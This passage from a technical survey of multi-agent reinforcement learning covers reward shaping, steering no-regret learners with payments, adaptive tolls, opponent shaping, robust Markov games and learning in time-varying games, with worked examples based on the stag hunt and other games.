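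These results show no benefit from this design, but they do not establish a fundamental limit. Akella used one task, with three runs per method and 5,000 episodes per run. The language-model experiment used twenty times as much training on a version of the same task. The scores are also hard to interpret. The environment's own reward is never positive, so MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include some of the hand-written bonuses that all three methods received. MAPPO's agents also covered fewer landmarks, 0.27 on average compared with 0.96 for the independent agents.

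Differences between the two designs could explain their results. ARMS trains its reward to match the environment's ranking and pools experience from all agents in one network. In Akella's system, each agent has a separate network that learns jointly with its policy, so each network gets less data. ARMS also helped agents that estimated their values independently, which suggests that learned shaping can work without a shared value estimate. But those agents shared one policy network, so the experiment did not test agents that learn entirely separately.

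### Whether language models end reward engineering

The July experiment gives little support to the claim, made by some researchers in January 2026, that language models bring reward engineering to an end. People designed the five features for each task, limited the weights and chose how far the weights could move in each episode. That last choice made the difference between 15% and 87% success in Simple Spread. Keddouri and colleagues also did not test weights set once by hand, and they acknowledge that these might have solved the foraging task equally well.

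New instructions did not reliably redirect trained agents either. Ten instructions had no effect on a fixed policy because the agents could not observe them. The team also tried training for another 5,000 episodes with the weights fixed for one new instruction. Success in Simple Spread fell from 80% to 0.5% or less for each of the three instructions they tried, so holding the weights constant was not enough to keep the agents stable.

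Other systems let a language model write the whole reward program. Bahrpeyma warns that such programs can contain loops that agents repeat to collect extra reward, or unintended incentives to end a task, and that selecting programs by test performance does not prove that they preserve the original solution. Restricting the model to writing a shaping potential removes the loops if the training code handles terminal states and stored rewards correctly. The language model in the July experiment was small, and a stronger one might choose better weights. The designer would still have to specify the original reward and decide what happens to old experience when the weights change.

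## Adjusting incentives while the agents learn

When a designer changes rewards during learning, the agents must adapt to those changes as well as to each other. In the Simple Spread experiment, new shaping weights in every episode cut success from 74% to 15%. Changing rewards can still be worth the risk if the designer doesn't know the agents' payoffs in advance, or if the right reward depends on how they behave. The two main ways to limit the damage are to announce one payment rule under which payments fall as the agents settle, or to revise the rewards so slowly that the agents nearly settle between revisions.

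### Payments that shrink as the agents settle

Steering means paying learning agents during play so that they move to behaviour chosen by the designer. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the agents have no regret, counting the payments as part of their rewards. The designer knows the game, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a bound $R(T)$ on each agent's regret over $T$ rounds. The target is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent $i$ plays a single action $d_i$. In a game with one state, the payment to agent $i$ is

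$$p_i = \pi_i(d_i)\Big(\alpha + 1 - \prod_{j \ne i}\pi_j(d_j)\Big).$$

An agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus $\alpha$. If any other agent deviates, the agent that kept to its target also receives 1, which covers the most it could lose by doing so. An agent that deviates from its own target receives no payment.

Take the stag hunt in which hunting stag together pays 4 and hare always pays 3, and divide the rewards by 4. With the target of both hunting stag, an agent now earns:

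| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. Once both agents hunt stag, the designer stops paying compensation and pays only the bonus.

The average payment can vanish because the bonus can shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. In any game, each round in which an agent deviates costs it at least $\alpha$. If it deviates in a share $\delta_i$ of rounds, its regret is at least $\alpha\delta_i T$, so up to a constant factor $\delta_i$ is at most $R(T)/(\alpha T)$. The designer's average payment to an agent is at most $\alpha$ plus the shares of rounds in which the others deviate. A smaller bonus is cheaper but allows more deviation, and Zhang and colleagues balance the two with

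$$\alpha = \sqrt{4nR(T)/T}.$$

For two agents with regret at most $\sqrt{T}$ over a million rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.09. This guarantees that the agents play the target in at least 91% of rounds and that each receives at most 0.18 per round on average. Halving these errors takes 16 times as many rounds.

The stag hunt doesn't need the bonus, because compensation alone puts stag 0.25 ahead of hare. Without the bonus, average payments shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T^{1/4}$. The bonus matters when an agent could leave the target without losing anything.

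The designer's total payments must still be allowed to grow. For any fixed budget $B$, Zhang and colleagues construct learners that play the bad equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds of a game that also has a good one, even though their regret stays below $2\sqrt{T}$. After an initial period, these learners play the bad equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the current offers. Otherwise, they choose actions for which the designer must pay more than 1/2, which the budget allows at most $2B$ times.

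Steering is harder when each round has several steps and the designer sees only the path that play took. In one version of the stag hunt, the designer can encourage a lone stag hunter without also paying agents that already cooperate, but only at points that play rarely reaches. With more agents, play reaches these points even less often and the payment there has to be larger, so no fixed cap on payments works for every such game. If the cap grows as $T^{1/8}$, steering succeeds, and both the average payments and the distance from the target shrink as $T^{-1/8}$. If agents randomise in the target, payments alone may not reach it, and the designer may also have to recommend actions.

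### Targets that need permanent payments

Average payments can fall to zero only if agents at the target have no reason to leave it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition. If each agent earns 3 when both cooperate and 5 for defecting alone, the designer must pay each agent at least 2 in every round to keep them cooperating, however long they have already done so.

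*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that information can sometimes replace money, but not always. In the paper's game, two agents decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the conditions and sends a public signal. An agent that doesn't invest earns 0, one that invests alone earns $z$, and two that invest together earn $z + y_G$ each in good conditions or $z + y_B$ in bad ones.

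Suppose conditions are good half the time, with $z = 1$, $y_G = 1$ and $y_B = -4$. When the agents invest together, each gets 2 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones, an average of −0.5. No signal can make the agents always invest, because each would earn more by never investing. Payments whose average shrinks to zero over time don't help either, because that average eventually falls below the 0.5 needed to cover the loss.

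Yorulmaz and colleagues propose a constant payment $M$ that makes investing better in both conditions. This requires $M > -(z + y_B)$, or more than 3 here (their printed inequality omits the minus sign). If the designer instead reveals nothing, the agents respond only to average rewards, and any payment above 0.5 for investing is enough.

They also suggest using information once, before repeated play, to give the agents a better starting point. With two actions and a 5% chance of failure, raising the initial probability of the best action from 50% to 90% reduces the leading term of their bound on deviations by about 28%, but doesn't change how fast the bound falls over time.

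### Learning the payoffs before steering

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method for a designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs. The designer offers one agent a payment $\Delta$ for a particular action and watches how often the agent chooses it. If the agent chooses the action in at least three-quarters of the rounds, $\Delta$ roughly covers the payoff gap between that action and the agent's best one. If it chooses the action in at most a quarter, the gap is roughly $\Delta$ or more. Meanwhile, the designer holds the other agents' behaviour nearly fixed by paying them 2 for a specified action, which outweighs any difference in their rewards.

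In the stag hunt example, an agent whose partner hunts hare earns 0.6 from hare and 0 from stag. The designer knows only that the gap between these rewards is between 0 and 1, so it tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for hunting stag. With a payment of 0.25, hare still earns the agent 0.35 more, so the agent mostly hunts hare. Allowing 0.05 for learning error, the designer concludes that the gap is at least 0.2. With a payment of 0.75, stag earns only 0.15 more, so the test may be inconclusive. At least one of the two payments always gives a clear result, which narrows the range, and the designer then repeats the test on the new range. Halving the final error takes about four times as many rounds.

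The full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, uses about $T^{3/4}$ of $T$ rounds for these tests. It improves its recommendations to the agents using the current estimates and pays them to comply. The recommendations approach the correlated equilibrium that is best for the designer, in which no agent gains by disobeying a recommendation after receiving it. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$, while disobedience and the designer's shortfall from its best value shrink as $T^{-1/4}$.

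The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. Over 10 million rounds, the schedule allows about 178,000 for tests. Even if regret is at most $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ rounds, narrowing every gap in the stag hunt for the first time takes 147,456 rounds with the simpler tests for one-state games, and the full algorithm uses longer tests. In simulations of the stag hunt, the agents began to obey the recommendations after their first few updates, but the recommendations moved more slowly towards having both agents hunt stag.

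The method also assumes that each agent keeps a separate learning state for each situation the designer announces and returns to that state when the situation recurs. An ordinary learner with one policy would carry what it learned in the tests into the steering rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

### Rewards that move slowly

Steering selects among equilibria that the designer knows or can compute. In other tasks the game has one equilibrium, which is inefficient because agents ignore the harm they do to others. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) correct this with prices that the designer updates while the agents learn.

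Each agent chooses a number $x_i$, such as how much of a shared resource to use, and wants to minimise its private cost $\ell_i(x)$ plus a payment $p_i x_i$. The designer wants to minimise a social cost $\Phi(x)$. At update $k$, the agents move part of the way towards the choice their learning rule suggests, and the designer moves each price part of the way towards a target:

$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma_k\big[f(x, p) - x\big], \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta_k\big[e(x) - p\big].$$

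Here $f$ is the agents' learning rule, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are step sizes, and $e$ lists the agents' externalities:

$$e_i(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big[\Phi(x) - \ell_i(x)\big].$$

The externality is the part of an action's marginal social cost that the agent doesn't already bear. At a fixed point of the updates, each price equals the externality at equilibrium. Adding the price to an agent's marginal private cost then gives the marginal social cost, so the agents' equilibrium conditions are those for minimising $\Phi$. Difference rewards similarly align agents with a team score. Under their assumptions, Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one such fixed point exists and that it is socially optimal.

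They illustrate the method with traffic on two roads, where the travel time on each equals the share of drivers using it. The externality on a road equals its traffic, because an extra driver delays everyone already there. If the tolls start at 1 and 0, all drivers take the second road. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tolls move to 0.9 and 0.1, and 10% of drivers switch to the first road. If drivers settle between updates, the difference between the tolls falls by 20% each time. Both tolls approach 1/2, traffic divides equally, and average travel time falls from 1 to 0.5.

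If the designer instead replaced each toll with the current externality ($\beta = 1$), the tolls would become 0 and 1. All drivers would move to the first road, then back after the next update, and would keep alternating forever.

Adjusting tolls by following the gradient of the social cost can also fail. When the tolls differ by more than 1, all drivers use one road, and a small change in either toll changes no driver's route. The gradient is therefore zero, and the tolls stay where they are. The externality update still lowers the toll on the empty road if that toll is positive.

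Convergence to the optimum requires the following:

- For every fixed price, the game has one equilibrium, which changes at most in proportion to the price.
- The social cost is smooth and strictly convex.
- For every fixed price, the agents' learning process converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.
- When the agents are always at equilibrium, the price process $\dot p = e(x^*(p)) - p$ is stable at the optimum. Prices and actions also stay bounded.
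- Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and $\beta_k/\gamma_k$ goes to zero.

For example, $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.9}$ meet the last condition. At the thousandth update, the agents' step is 0.016 and the designer's is 0.002, so prices close about an eighth as large a fraction of their remaining gap as the agents do. Both steps keep shrinking, so the system responds increasingly slowly to later changes. For general road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only from nearby starting points and under an extra condition. The stag hunt fails the first condition because it has several equilibria.

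### Calculating payments before play

If the designer knows how each agent will respond, it can choose all the payments before play. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in September for a leader and several followers. Each follower $i$ solves its own Markov decision process with an added payment $x_i(s,a)$, and no follower affects another's rewards or transitions. The leader's reward depends on all of them:

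$$\max_{x,\theta}\; V_{\mathrm{leader}}(\pi_\theta) - w\,C(x) \quad \text{subject to each } \pi_{\theta_i} \text{ being a best response to } x_i,$$

where $C(x)$ is the cost of the payments and $w$ its weight. This is a bilevel problem, because the followers' optimisation problems appear as constraints in the leader's.

In one example, two followers each have their own goal, and the leader wants each to visit the other's goal instead. The smallest payment that changes a follower's behaviour is 1 for follower 1 and 2 for follower 2.

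| Payments | Leader's reward | Reward minus payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to follower 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 to follower 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

Paying only follower 1 is best, but all four choices are stationary points. If the leader starts by paying no one, for example, a small offer costs money without changing any behaviour. Wei and colleagues' algorithm provably approaches a stationary point, but not necessarily a good one. In a grid task with two robots, three initialisations gave the leader final scores of 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94. The best run started from policies chosen to maximise the leader's reward.

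The method assumes that a follower with several best responses chooses the one the leader prefers. In the example, a payment of exactly 1 leaves follower 1 indifferent, so a cautious leader would offer slightly more. The algorithm also computes the followers' policies itself, so the experiment doesn't show that separate learners would reach the same policies.

### Agents that shape one another

An agent can also influence how others learn without being their designer, which researchers call opponent shaping. LOLA, introduced in 2018 by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, chooses its parameters by looking one learning step ahead. Agent 1 seeks to maximise

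$$J_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how its own policy will affect the other agent's next update. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, a LOLA agent must know its opponent's learning rule, and it ignores any effect beyond the opponent's next update.

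*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) applied a similar idea to an outside planner, which chose extra rewards and penalties by predicting how they would change the agents' next updates. In some games cooperation lasted after the planner stopped, while others required continued but smaller incentives. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues let the agents reward one another, and each agent learned how the rewards it gave would affect its own later return.

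*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea on language models with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed the opponent. It also saw counts of all earlier outcomes in those five episodes. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

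| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Shaping moved both agents to the better equilibrium in the stag hunt, where 90% of pairs of ordinary learners had settled on hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method left the opponent with almost nothing. Giving an ordinary learner a fuller history did not produce these effects.

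The exploited opponent could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its regret was at least 0.9 per round. The steering theorems therefore don't cover learners like this one. The experiments used one small model and two-action games, so they don't show how larger models would respond or what would happen if the agents could negotiate.

### Rewarding an agent for a stable partner

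Influence can also make a partner easier to learn with. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, add a reward for keeping the partner's strategy unchanged. Their agent estimates a summary $z^j$ of the partner's strategy in interaction $j$ from the previous interaction, and maximises

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = (1-\beta)R_{\mathrm{task}} - \beta\, d(z^j, z^{j-1}),$$

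where $d$ measures the change in strategy and $\beta$ is the weight on stability. In the simplest version, $d$ is 1 if the partner's strategy has changed and 0 otherwise. Their illustration is a volleyball player who steps back from a ball between two teammates, so that the partner learns to take it every time. In seven simulated tasks, including driving and robotic manipulation, they report that stabilising the partner helped the agent earn the task reward more efficiently.

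The method assumes that the partner keeps one strategy within each interaction and that the agent's behaviour can influence the partner's strategy in the next. Wang and colleagues argue that stabilising the partner's strategy shouldn't reduce task reward in the long run if the agent can keep the partner at a strategy at least as good for the task as any other. But the stability term rewards a bad strategy as much as a good one. If the partner always hunts hare, the agent gets the full stability reward, and a switch to stag incurs a one-time penalty. Weighting the stability term too heavily could also discourage useful changes in strategy when the environment changes.

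### Agents that plan around the designer

A no-regret learner treats the designer's offers as given, but a forward-looking agent may accept a loss now to change later offers. Whether this benefits the agent depends on the payment rule.

The fixed rule from Zhang and colleagues still works when one such agent plays among no-regret learners. The others keep moving to the target because their target actions are best whatever the agent does. Once they reach it, the agent can't gain by deviating, since the target is an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the rule works even if both agents plan ahead, because neither can earn more than $1+\alpha$ in a round.

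Learn-Compute-Steer offers much larger compensation, which two forward-looking agents can exploit together. With two agents and 10 million rounds, it pays about 120 to an agent that obeys while its partner disobeys. In the stag hunt, the agents can take turns disobeying and average about 60 per round each, compared with about 1.13 if both always hunt stag. The designer's average payments then no longer shrink toward zero. The no-regret assumption excludes this behaviour because each agent would have earned more by obeying in the rounds when it disobeyed.

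An agent can also mislead a designer who is still running tests to learn its payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, suppose the designer wants both agents at venue A, where agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 1. At venue B, these payoffs are reversed. During the tests, agent 2 can act as though it would rather go to B alone than join agent 1 at A. The designer then concludes that meeting at A is not an equilibrium and steers both agents to B. Agent 2 loses reward in the test rounds, but these make up a shrinking share of play, and in every later round it earns 1 more than it would have at A.

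An agent large enough to affect its own price can manipulate slowly adjusted prices. Suppose an agent's private cost for using an amount $x$ of a shared channel is $\tfrac12x^2 - 4x$, and its use costs others $\tfrac12x^2$. The social optimum is $x = 2$. The externality update sets the price $p$ at $x$, and an agent that takes the price as given uses $4 - p$, so use and price both settle at 2. But an agent that cares equally about all future rounds knows that lower use will lower its price. It minimises $\tfrac12x^2 - 4x + x^2$, where the last term is its payment, and settles at 1.33. At that price, it would gain in the short run by using 2.67, but it holds back to keep the price low. The optimality result of Maheshwari and colleagues therefore applies to agents that take prices as given. Individual drivers in a large population do so because none can noticeably affect a toll, but the operator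 of a large fleet may not.

Adjusting prices more slowly reduces this incentive if the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent settles at about 1.42 when the designer's step size is 0.5, and at 1.98 when it is 0.002. A designer who knows the harm function can remove the incentive by charging the full harm, $\tfrac12x^2$, under a fixed formula. The agent's total cost then equals the social cost, so it chooses 2 however far ahead it plans. Followers also cannot manipulate the payments from Wei and colleagues if the leader already knows the followers' rewards and commits to the payments before play.

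## Holding up when the environment or the other agents change

The guarantees so far mostly assume that agents will act in the game where they learned. But a simulator may get the friction of a floor wrong, leaving a fixed difference of unknown size between training and use. Agents can prepare for such a difference before use by planning for the worst plausible model. If the environment keeps drifting, as when demand for a service shifts a little every day, the equilibrium keeps moving and agents have to keep learning. A robot may also get a new partner with unfamiliar habits and have only a few minutes to adjust.

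### Planning for the worst model

A robust Markov game replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. Each agent values a joint policy by its return under the worst member of the set:

$$V_i^{\pi,\mathcal{U}}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise this worst-case return by changing only its own policy.

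In the stag hunt where hare always gives a reward of 3, suppose that two agents hunting stag together catch it with probability 0.8. A catch gives each of them 5, so each averages 4. The designer fears that the real success rate may be only 0.5 and includes both models in the set of possible models.

| | Training model | Second model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
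| **Both hunt hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the training model, both outcomes are equilibria and stag is better. In the robust game, hare is the best response to either action, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to hunt hare. Compared with both hunting stag, this gives each agent 1 less if the training model is right and 0.5 more if the second model is right. Its average reward is therefore higher only if the second model has a probability above 2/3. The robust objective doesn't include these probabilities, so the designer has to consider them when choosing the set of models.

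Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a set with an adjustable size $R$. At each step, an adversary chooses the next state with probability $R$. If the ordinary model gives the next states probabilities $p$ and they are worth $u$, their worst-case value is

$$(1-R)\,p^{\top}u + R\min_s u(s).$$

If a failed hunt is worth 0, hunting stag together is now worth $4(1-R)$. It remains an equilibrium up to $R = 0.25$, and agents that reach it lose nothing in ordinary performance. But its margin over hunting hare shrinks to $1-4R$, so it becomes harder to reach. At $R = 0.1$, an agent must expect its partner to hunt stag with probability above 0.83, up from 0.75. Above $R = 0.25$, the agents switch to hare and their ordinary return falls from 4 to 3.

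The same $R$ lowers the value of long tasks more than that of short ones because the adversary can intervene at every step. If the worst state offers no further reward, then at $R = 0.1$ a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as in the ordinary model. Agents may then avoid a long task that they would usually complete.

If all agents share one reward and one uncertainty set, they also share one worst-case return, which is a potential function for the game. Difference rewards generally lose this property because the worst-case model can differ between agents. Even with a shared reward, the earlier convergence theorems for policy gradient do not apply directly, because they need a smooth potential and the minimum over models may not be smooth.

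### What robustness costs in computation and data

Robust Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof that when rewards are uncertain, the problem is PPAD-hard even for two agents with opposed rewards. Without uncertainty, such games are easy to solve. Researchers therefore often aim for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared source recommends actions and no agent can raise its worst-case return by ignoring the recommendations. In tasks of fixed length, no-regret learners can find one by working back from the last step. As in ordinary Markov games, however, the result may not consist of independent stationary policies.

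Adding agents also raises the need for data. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state, and earlier methods for the standard uncertainty set sampled each of them. In November 2026, Wang proved that this is unnecessary. Up to logarithmic factors, the new method needs

$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $S$ is the number of states, $A_*$ the largest number of actions any one agent has, $H$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. In this set, an adversary can move up to a share $\rho_i$ of the probability to other next states, and $D$ is the largest value of $\min(H, 1/\rho_i)$ among the agents.

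The earlier bound, $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, is better for small teams. With five actions per agent, ten steps, $\rho_i = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, Wang's bound becomes smaller at six agents. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it becomes smaller only at nine, because halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies Wang's bound by 16 and the earlier one by 4.

Other results avoid the exponential growth by defining the set differently. Suppose a partner chooses between two actions with equal probability. One leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and the adversary can move half the probability. If the adversary acts after seeing the joint action, the two cases are worth 0 and 1/2, so the average value is 1/4. If it acts on the average of the two transitions, the value is 0. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) defines the set the second way and assumes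 that each agent's rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Its bound of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ doesn't depend on the number of states or joint actions, but doubling the task length $H$ multiplies it by 512.

For the contamination set, Jiao and Li need $H^3S\sum_i A_i\min(H,1/R)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which they prove is close to the minimum for a fixed number of agents. A larger $R$ reduces the data required because less of the future depends on the unknown model. All three bounds assume a simulator that the designer can query at any state and joint action.

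### Following a moving equilibrium

Preparing for a fixed set of models does not help once drift has carried the game outside the set, so the agents have to go on learning. Suppose each round of learning shrinks their distance $d_t$ from the equilibrium by 10%, and the equilibrium then moves by at most 0.01. The distance satisfies

$$d_{t+1} \le 0.9\,d_t + 0.01.$$

The two effects balance at a distance of 0.1. Agents that start at a distance of 1 are within about 0.21 of the equilibrium after 20 rounds, and in the long run their distance is at most 0.1. In general, if learning removes a share $c$ of the distance each round and the equilibrium moves by $\delta$, the long-run bound is $\delta/c$.

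Strong monotonicity, the condition that earlier gave a unique risk-averse equilibrium, is one source of this shrinkage. Under it, the gradients always push the agents back towards equilibrium, and its constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly. If the gradients change at most $L$ times as fast as the agents' choices, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by at most $1 - 2\eta\alpha + \eta^2L^2$. With $\alpha = L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.81, so the distance shrinks by the 10% assumed above.

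Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, extend this to noisy gradients and irregular drift. They measure drift by the total variation of the equilibrium, the sum of all its movements:

$$V(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_{t+1}^* - x_t^*\rVert.$$

The tracking error is the sum over rounds of the squared distance between the agents' choices and the current equilibrium. In strongly monotone games, if $V(T)$ grows like $T^r$ and the step sizes shrink like $t^{-(1-r)/3}$, the expected tracking error grows at most like $T^{(2+r)/3}$. For example, if $V(T)$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bound on the average squared distance shrinks like $T^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. Under a steady drift of 0.01 per round, $V(T)$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound on the average doesn't shrink.

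### Why shrinking steps slow adaptation

When a game changes at first but eventually stabilises, shrinking steps help because they average out noise. Duvocelle and colleagues prove that the agents then converge to the final game's equilibrium with probability 1 if that game is strictly monotone (a weaker condition that still gives a single equilibrium) and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Steps of $1/t$ are enough if the game's gradients approach their final form at least as fast as some power of $1/t$.

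The same steps make an agent slow to adapt to a late change. Suppose an agent moves a fraction $1/t$ of the way towards its current target in round $t$. Its position is then the average of all targets so far. If the target jumps by 1 after 1,000 rounds, the agent needs another 1,000 rounds to close half the gap and 9,000 to come within 0.1 of the new target. If it instead moves a constant 0.1 of the way each round, it needs 7 and 22 rounds respectively.

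No single rate of step-size decay gives the best result for both convergence and tracking. With step sizes of $t^{-p}$ and noisy feedback, the convergence theorem requires $p$ above 1/2, but the value of $p$ that gives the best tracking bound is never above 1/3.

A constant step also keeps reacting to noise. If the target moves by 0.01 per round and each observation of it carries independent noise with standard deviation 1, a step of 0.01 gives the agent a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.00, almost all of it from lagging behind. A step of 0.5 gives an error of 0.58, almost all from noise. The best step is about 0.07, with an error of 0.24. A designer who expects drift can therefore keep the step size above a minimum, or let it shrink and reset it when a test detects a change, much as AWESOME restarts when another agent's behaviour shifts.

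### Games without strong monotonicity

Matching pennies is not strongly monotone, and ordinary gradient learners circle its equilibrium even when nothing drifts. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, study optimistic gradient descent, in which each agent predicts that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. In two-agent zero-sum games with a constant step size, they prove that

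$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{gap}_t^2 = O(1 + V_{\mathrm{eq}} + V_A),$$

where $\mathrm{gap}_t$ is the most either agent could gain by deviating in round $t$, and $V_A$ sums the squared changes in the payoffs.

The term $V_{\mathrm{eq}}$ measures how much approximate equilibria move, which can be much less than exact ones move. For example, if two actions earn 1 and 1.001 and swap rewards every round, the best action changes every round. But an agent that stays with one action loses at most 0.001 per round, and $V_{\mathrm{eq}}$ counts only that small loss.

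In potential games, ordinary gradient learning is enough. The bound on the squared gaps then depends on the potential's largest drop at any joint policy from one round to the next. Cutting that drop to a quarter in every round halves the long-run bound on the typical gap. Under common or difference rewards, the potential is the team score, so a designer who can estimate how fast the score will drift can predict how this bound will change.

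A designer can also add a penalty that makes the game strongly monotone, although this moves the equilibrium. In one version of matching pennies, for example, changing payoffs move the equilibrium by 0.01 per round but keep it within 0.2 of even mixing. Each agent's reward is reduced by $\tau/2$ times the squared difference between its probability of heads and 1/2. The table uses the fastest constant step size for each $\tau$. Bias is the distance between the penalised equilibrium and the true one, and lag is how far the agents trail behind the penalised one.

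| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Distance removed per round | Largest lag | Largest bias | Largest total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 55% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, the distance between the agents' policies and their target never shrinks. With a heavy penalty, the agents can follow the target closely, but the target stays near choosing every action with equal probability, whatever the payoffs are. An entropy bonus has a similar effect.

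Strong monotonicity also reduces how much small changes add to the bound by Anagnostides and colleagues. If each game lasts long enough before the next change, the bound sums the squared movements of the equilibrium. A hundred moves of 0.01 then add only 0.01 in total, compared with 1 for a single move of 1.

An unsuitable measure can give a large error even when agents track a changing equilibrium perfectly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give an example in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* in which the equilibrium value is 0 in the first half of play and 1 in the second. Over 1,000 rounds, agents that play the equilibrium perfectly produce a total payoff of 500. But the game formed by adding all the payoff tables has a value of 0, so an earlier measure based on that game gives an error of 500. Comparing each round's payoff with that round's equilibrium value gives an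 error of 0.

### Guarantees against any opponent

The tracking results assume that all agents use suitable learning rules. A no-regret guarantee does not need this assumption. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays Rock in the first half of the games and Paper in the second. Over 1,000 games, equilibrium play earns 0 on average, while always playing Paper earns 500. A no-regret learner earns at least close to 500. A learner that noticed the switch at once could earn nearly 1,000, but low regret doesn't require this.

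This guarantee is much harder to obtain when the game has several steps. For example, an opponent might open a gate at the end of an episode only if the agent has picked the correct one of two actions at every step. The opponent remembers the agent's choices, but the state doesn't show whether they were correct. With 20 steps there are about a million possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret against an opponent with memory grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been about $2^H$ of them, where $H$ is the number of steps. The opponent in this proof never changes its policy. Nearly the same bound holds for an opponent without memory that picks one of $H$ fixed policies at random in each episode.

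If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the amount of data needed is no longer an obstacle. Regret against the best fixed memoryless policy then grows only like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, whatever the opponent does. A designer who supplies all the agents could make them reveal their policies. But Liu and colleagues prove that achieving low regret remains computationally hard, even if the agent also knows the game and the opponent picks from a small, known set of policies.

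This difficulty can also arise without hostile opponents. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) shows that, unless PPAD = P, even two agents that learn independently and use memoryless policies cannot both achieve low regret efficiently in every Markov game.

Ordinary regret also ignores how an opponent would have reacted to different play, as in the earlier tit-for-tat example. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies policy regret, which accounts for those reactions. In general, achieving low policy regret also requires too much data. If the opponent's responses satisfy a structural condition, algorithms can limit policy regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, though parts of these algorithms are computationally inefficient.

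### Training with varied partners

Instead of seeking a guarantee against every opponent, a designer can train an agent for the partners it is likely to meet. The usual method first creates a population $\mathcal{P}$ of partners, then freezes them and trains one agent, the cooperator, to maximise its average return with them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right].$$

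Researchers test the result by zero-shot coordination, in which the agent has to work with an unfamiliar partner without further training.

Designers can use rewards to create the population of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a different random shaping reward to each partner's training so that the partners develop different habits. Unlike potential-based shaping, these extra rewards are meant to change behaviour.

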